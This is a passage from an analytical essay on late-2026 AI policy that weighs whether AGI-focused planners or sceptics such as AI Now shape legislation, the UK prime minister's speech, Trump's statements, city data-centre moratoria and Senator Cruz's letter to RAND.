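The bills before Congress in December 2026 are also a mixed sign. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, counted three major proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. A sceptic about timelines could support most of this, as Mallaby does when he calls for compulsory tests. But two measures depend on taking the planners' fears seriously. One draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. Sanders is on the left and his complaints about big companies are much like AI Now's, so one politician can support both camps' causes.

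The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further in a speech on November 30, 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. The AI Futures Project, which had published its shorter timelines twenty days earlier, has almost exactly the same worry. But Amodei had made similar warnings since September, and people worried about long-term risk had been influential in Britain for years. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on such risks, largely dominated the country's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Burnham's speech is good evidence that the idea has reached the top of a government, but not of whose influence brought it there. So far he has promised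 to chair a cabinet committee and to seek an international compact in 2027, and has indicated that a British AI bill should wait for international principles.

### Signs of the sceptics' influence

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention AGI, but the best-known arguments for leaving it out were published too late to have influenced the plan. The CNAS commentary in The Center Square appeared a week after the plan, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay followed in September. Older criticism might have influenced the plan, but nobody has produced a draft or an official's recollection showing that it did.

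The omission may not have meant much, since an administration can race towards AGI without using the word. The *Foreign Affairs* essay itself points out that the plan emphasized frontier AI, new infrastructure and a race for technological dominance, and quotes *Time* magazine's view that it would grant many of the top AI companies' greatest wishes. On its contents, the plan was a partial success for the analysts who want faster adoption and a defeat for AI Now, which opposes giving the companies so much help.

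Trump seemed to join the sceptics on September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On October 4 he announced a task force named the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name leaves unclear whether the force is supposed to prevent superintelligence, prepare for it or build it first, though some planners might take it as a victory. In November, according to Reuters, Trump said that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. A think tank would be unwise to claim credit for any one of these statements, since Trump was likely to contradict it within a month.

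AI Now has had more success in cities. On October 19, 2026, it co-hosted the People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that the rapid spread of AI is not inevitable and that public officials should hold the companies accountable. Gizmodo reported that he also backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. AI Now also argues that the spread of AI is not inevitable, so his speech is evidence that it had access to him and that he partly adopted its position. However, the moratorium already existed, and Mamdani would have known without AI Now that voters dislike large companies and high electricity bills.

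The sceptics' allies probably affect the industry most through opposition to data centres. Reuters reported in November that investors feared the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction. A delay would hold back the companies whatever anyone believed about AGI, so it is weak evidence that the hype charge has persuaded people. Residents may oppose a data centre because of noise, water or the price of power, or because they fear that AGI is coming, and none of these reasons requires believing that timeline claims are marketing.

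The sceptics have placed people in government too. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, invited AI Now's leaders to advise it on AI in 2021. The crowd at the Assembly cheered Lina Khan, who led the agency under Biden, when she spoke there. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who calls the focus on cataclysmic AI risk "speculative science fiction", co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Biden administration therefore took advice from both sides at once, with CSET's alumni working on chips and security and the critics on consumers and civil rights.

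### Agreement for other reasons

Cruz's letter to RAND is an odd case of an official agreeing with the sceptics. Cruz accused RAND of helping to write rules that would protect established AI companies, and pointed to its money from Open Philanthropy and its ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. AI Now could have made much of the same argument. But Cruz also dismissed the harms that worried the administration, including disinformation, as "amorphous", called the government's safety standards "woke", and treated the whole order as an attempt to control what Americans may say. AI Now wants regulators to act against discrimination and other damage from systems already in use, and Cruz's reasoning would leave them with less power to do so.

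In one footnote, Cruz cites "The Siren Song of AI Safety" for Vice President Harris's broad definition of AI risks, which covered threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. The essay appeared in Tech Policy Press, the site that published Hanna and Bender's attack on AGI as a myth. The sceptics had wanted Washington to adopt this definition, but Cruz quoted it as a reason to fear the order, so counting the footnote as evidence of their influence would be misleading.
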